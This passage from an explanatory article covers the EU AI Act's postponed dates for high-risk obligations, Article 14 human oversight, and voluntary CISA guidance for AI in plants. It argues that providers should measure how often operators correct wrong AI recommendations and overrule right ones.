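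The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the obligations. Those for stand-alone systems had been due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, are:

| Type of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
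| AI built into products under EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review confirms that the first group includes critical infrastructure and gives machinery as an example of the second.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch and does not itself require a trial with planted errors. Other parts of the Act require providers to test the system and document an assessment of the oversight measures it needs. A provider could measure *c* and *r* as part of that work. A warning about automation bias and an override button give operators a chance to correct the system, but without such a measurement the provider has not shown that operators use it.

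The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners applies more directly to plants but is voluntary. It recommends testing AI away from the production system, measuring its false positives and false negatives, and setting performance indicators. It also states that "human oversight helps detect and correct potential errors", but doesn't recommend measuring how often this happens. Its worked example is a predictive-maintenance tool for a generator, whose success metrics are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. A plant could meet all three while its staff approved every wrong recommendation, so it should also measure the share of wrong recommendations that staff correct and the share of right ones that they overrule.
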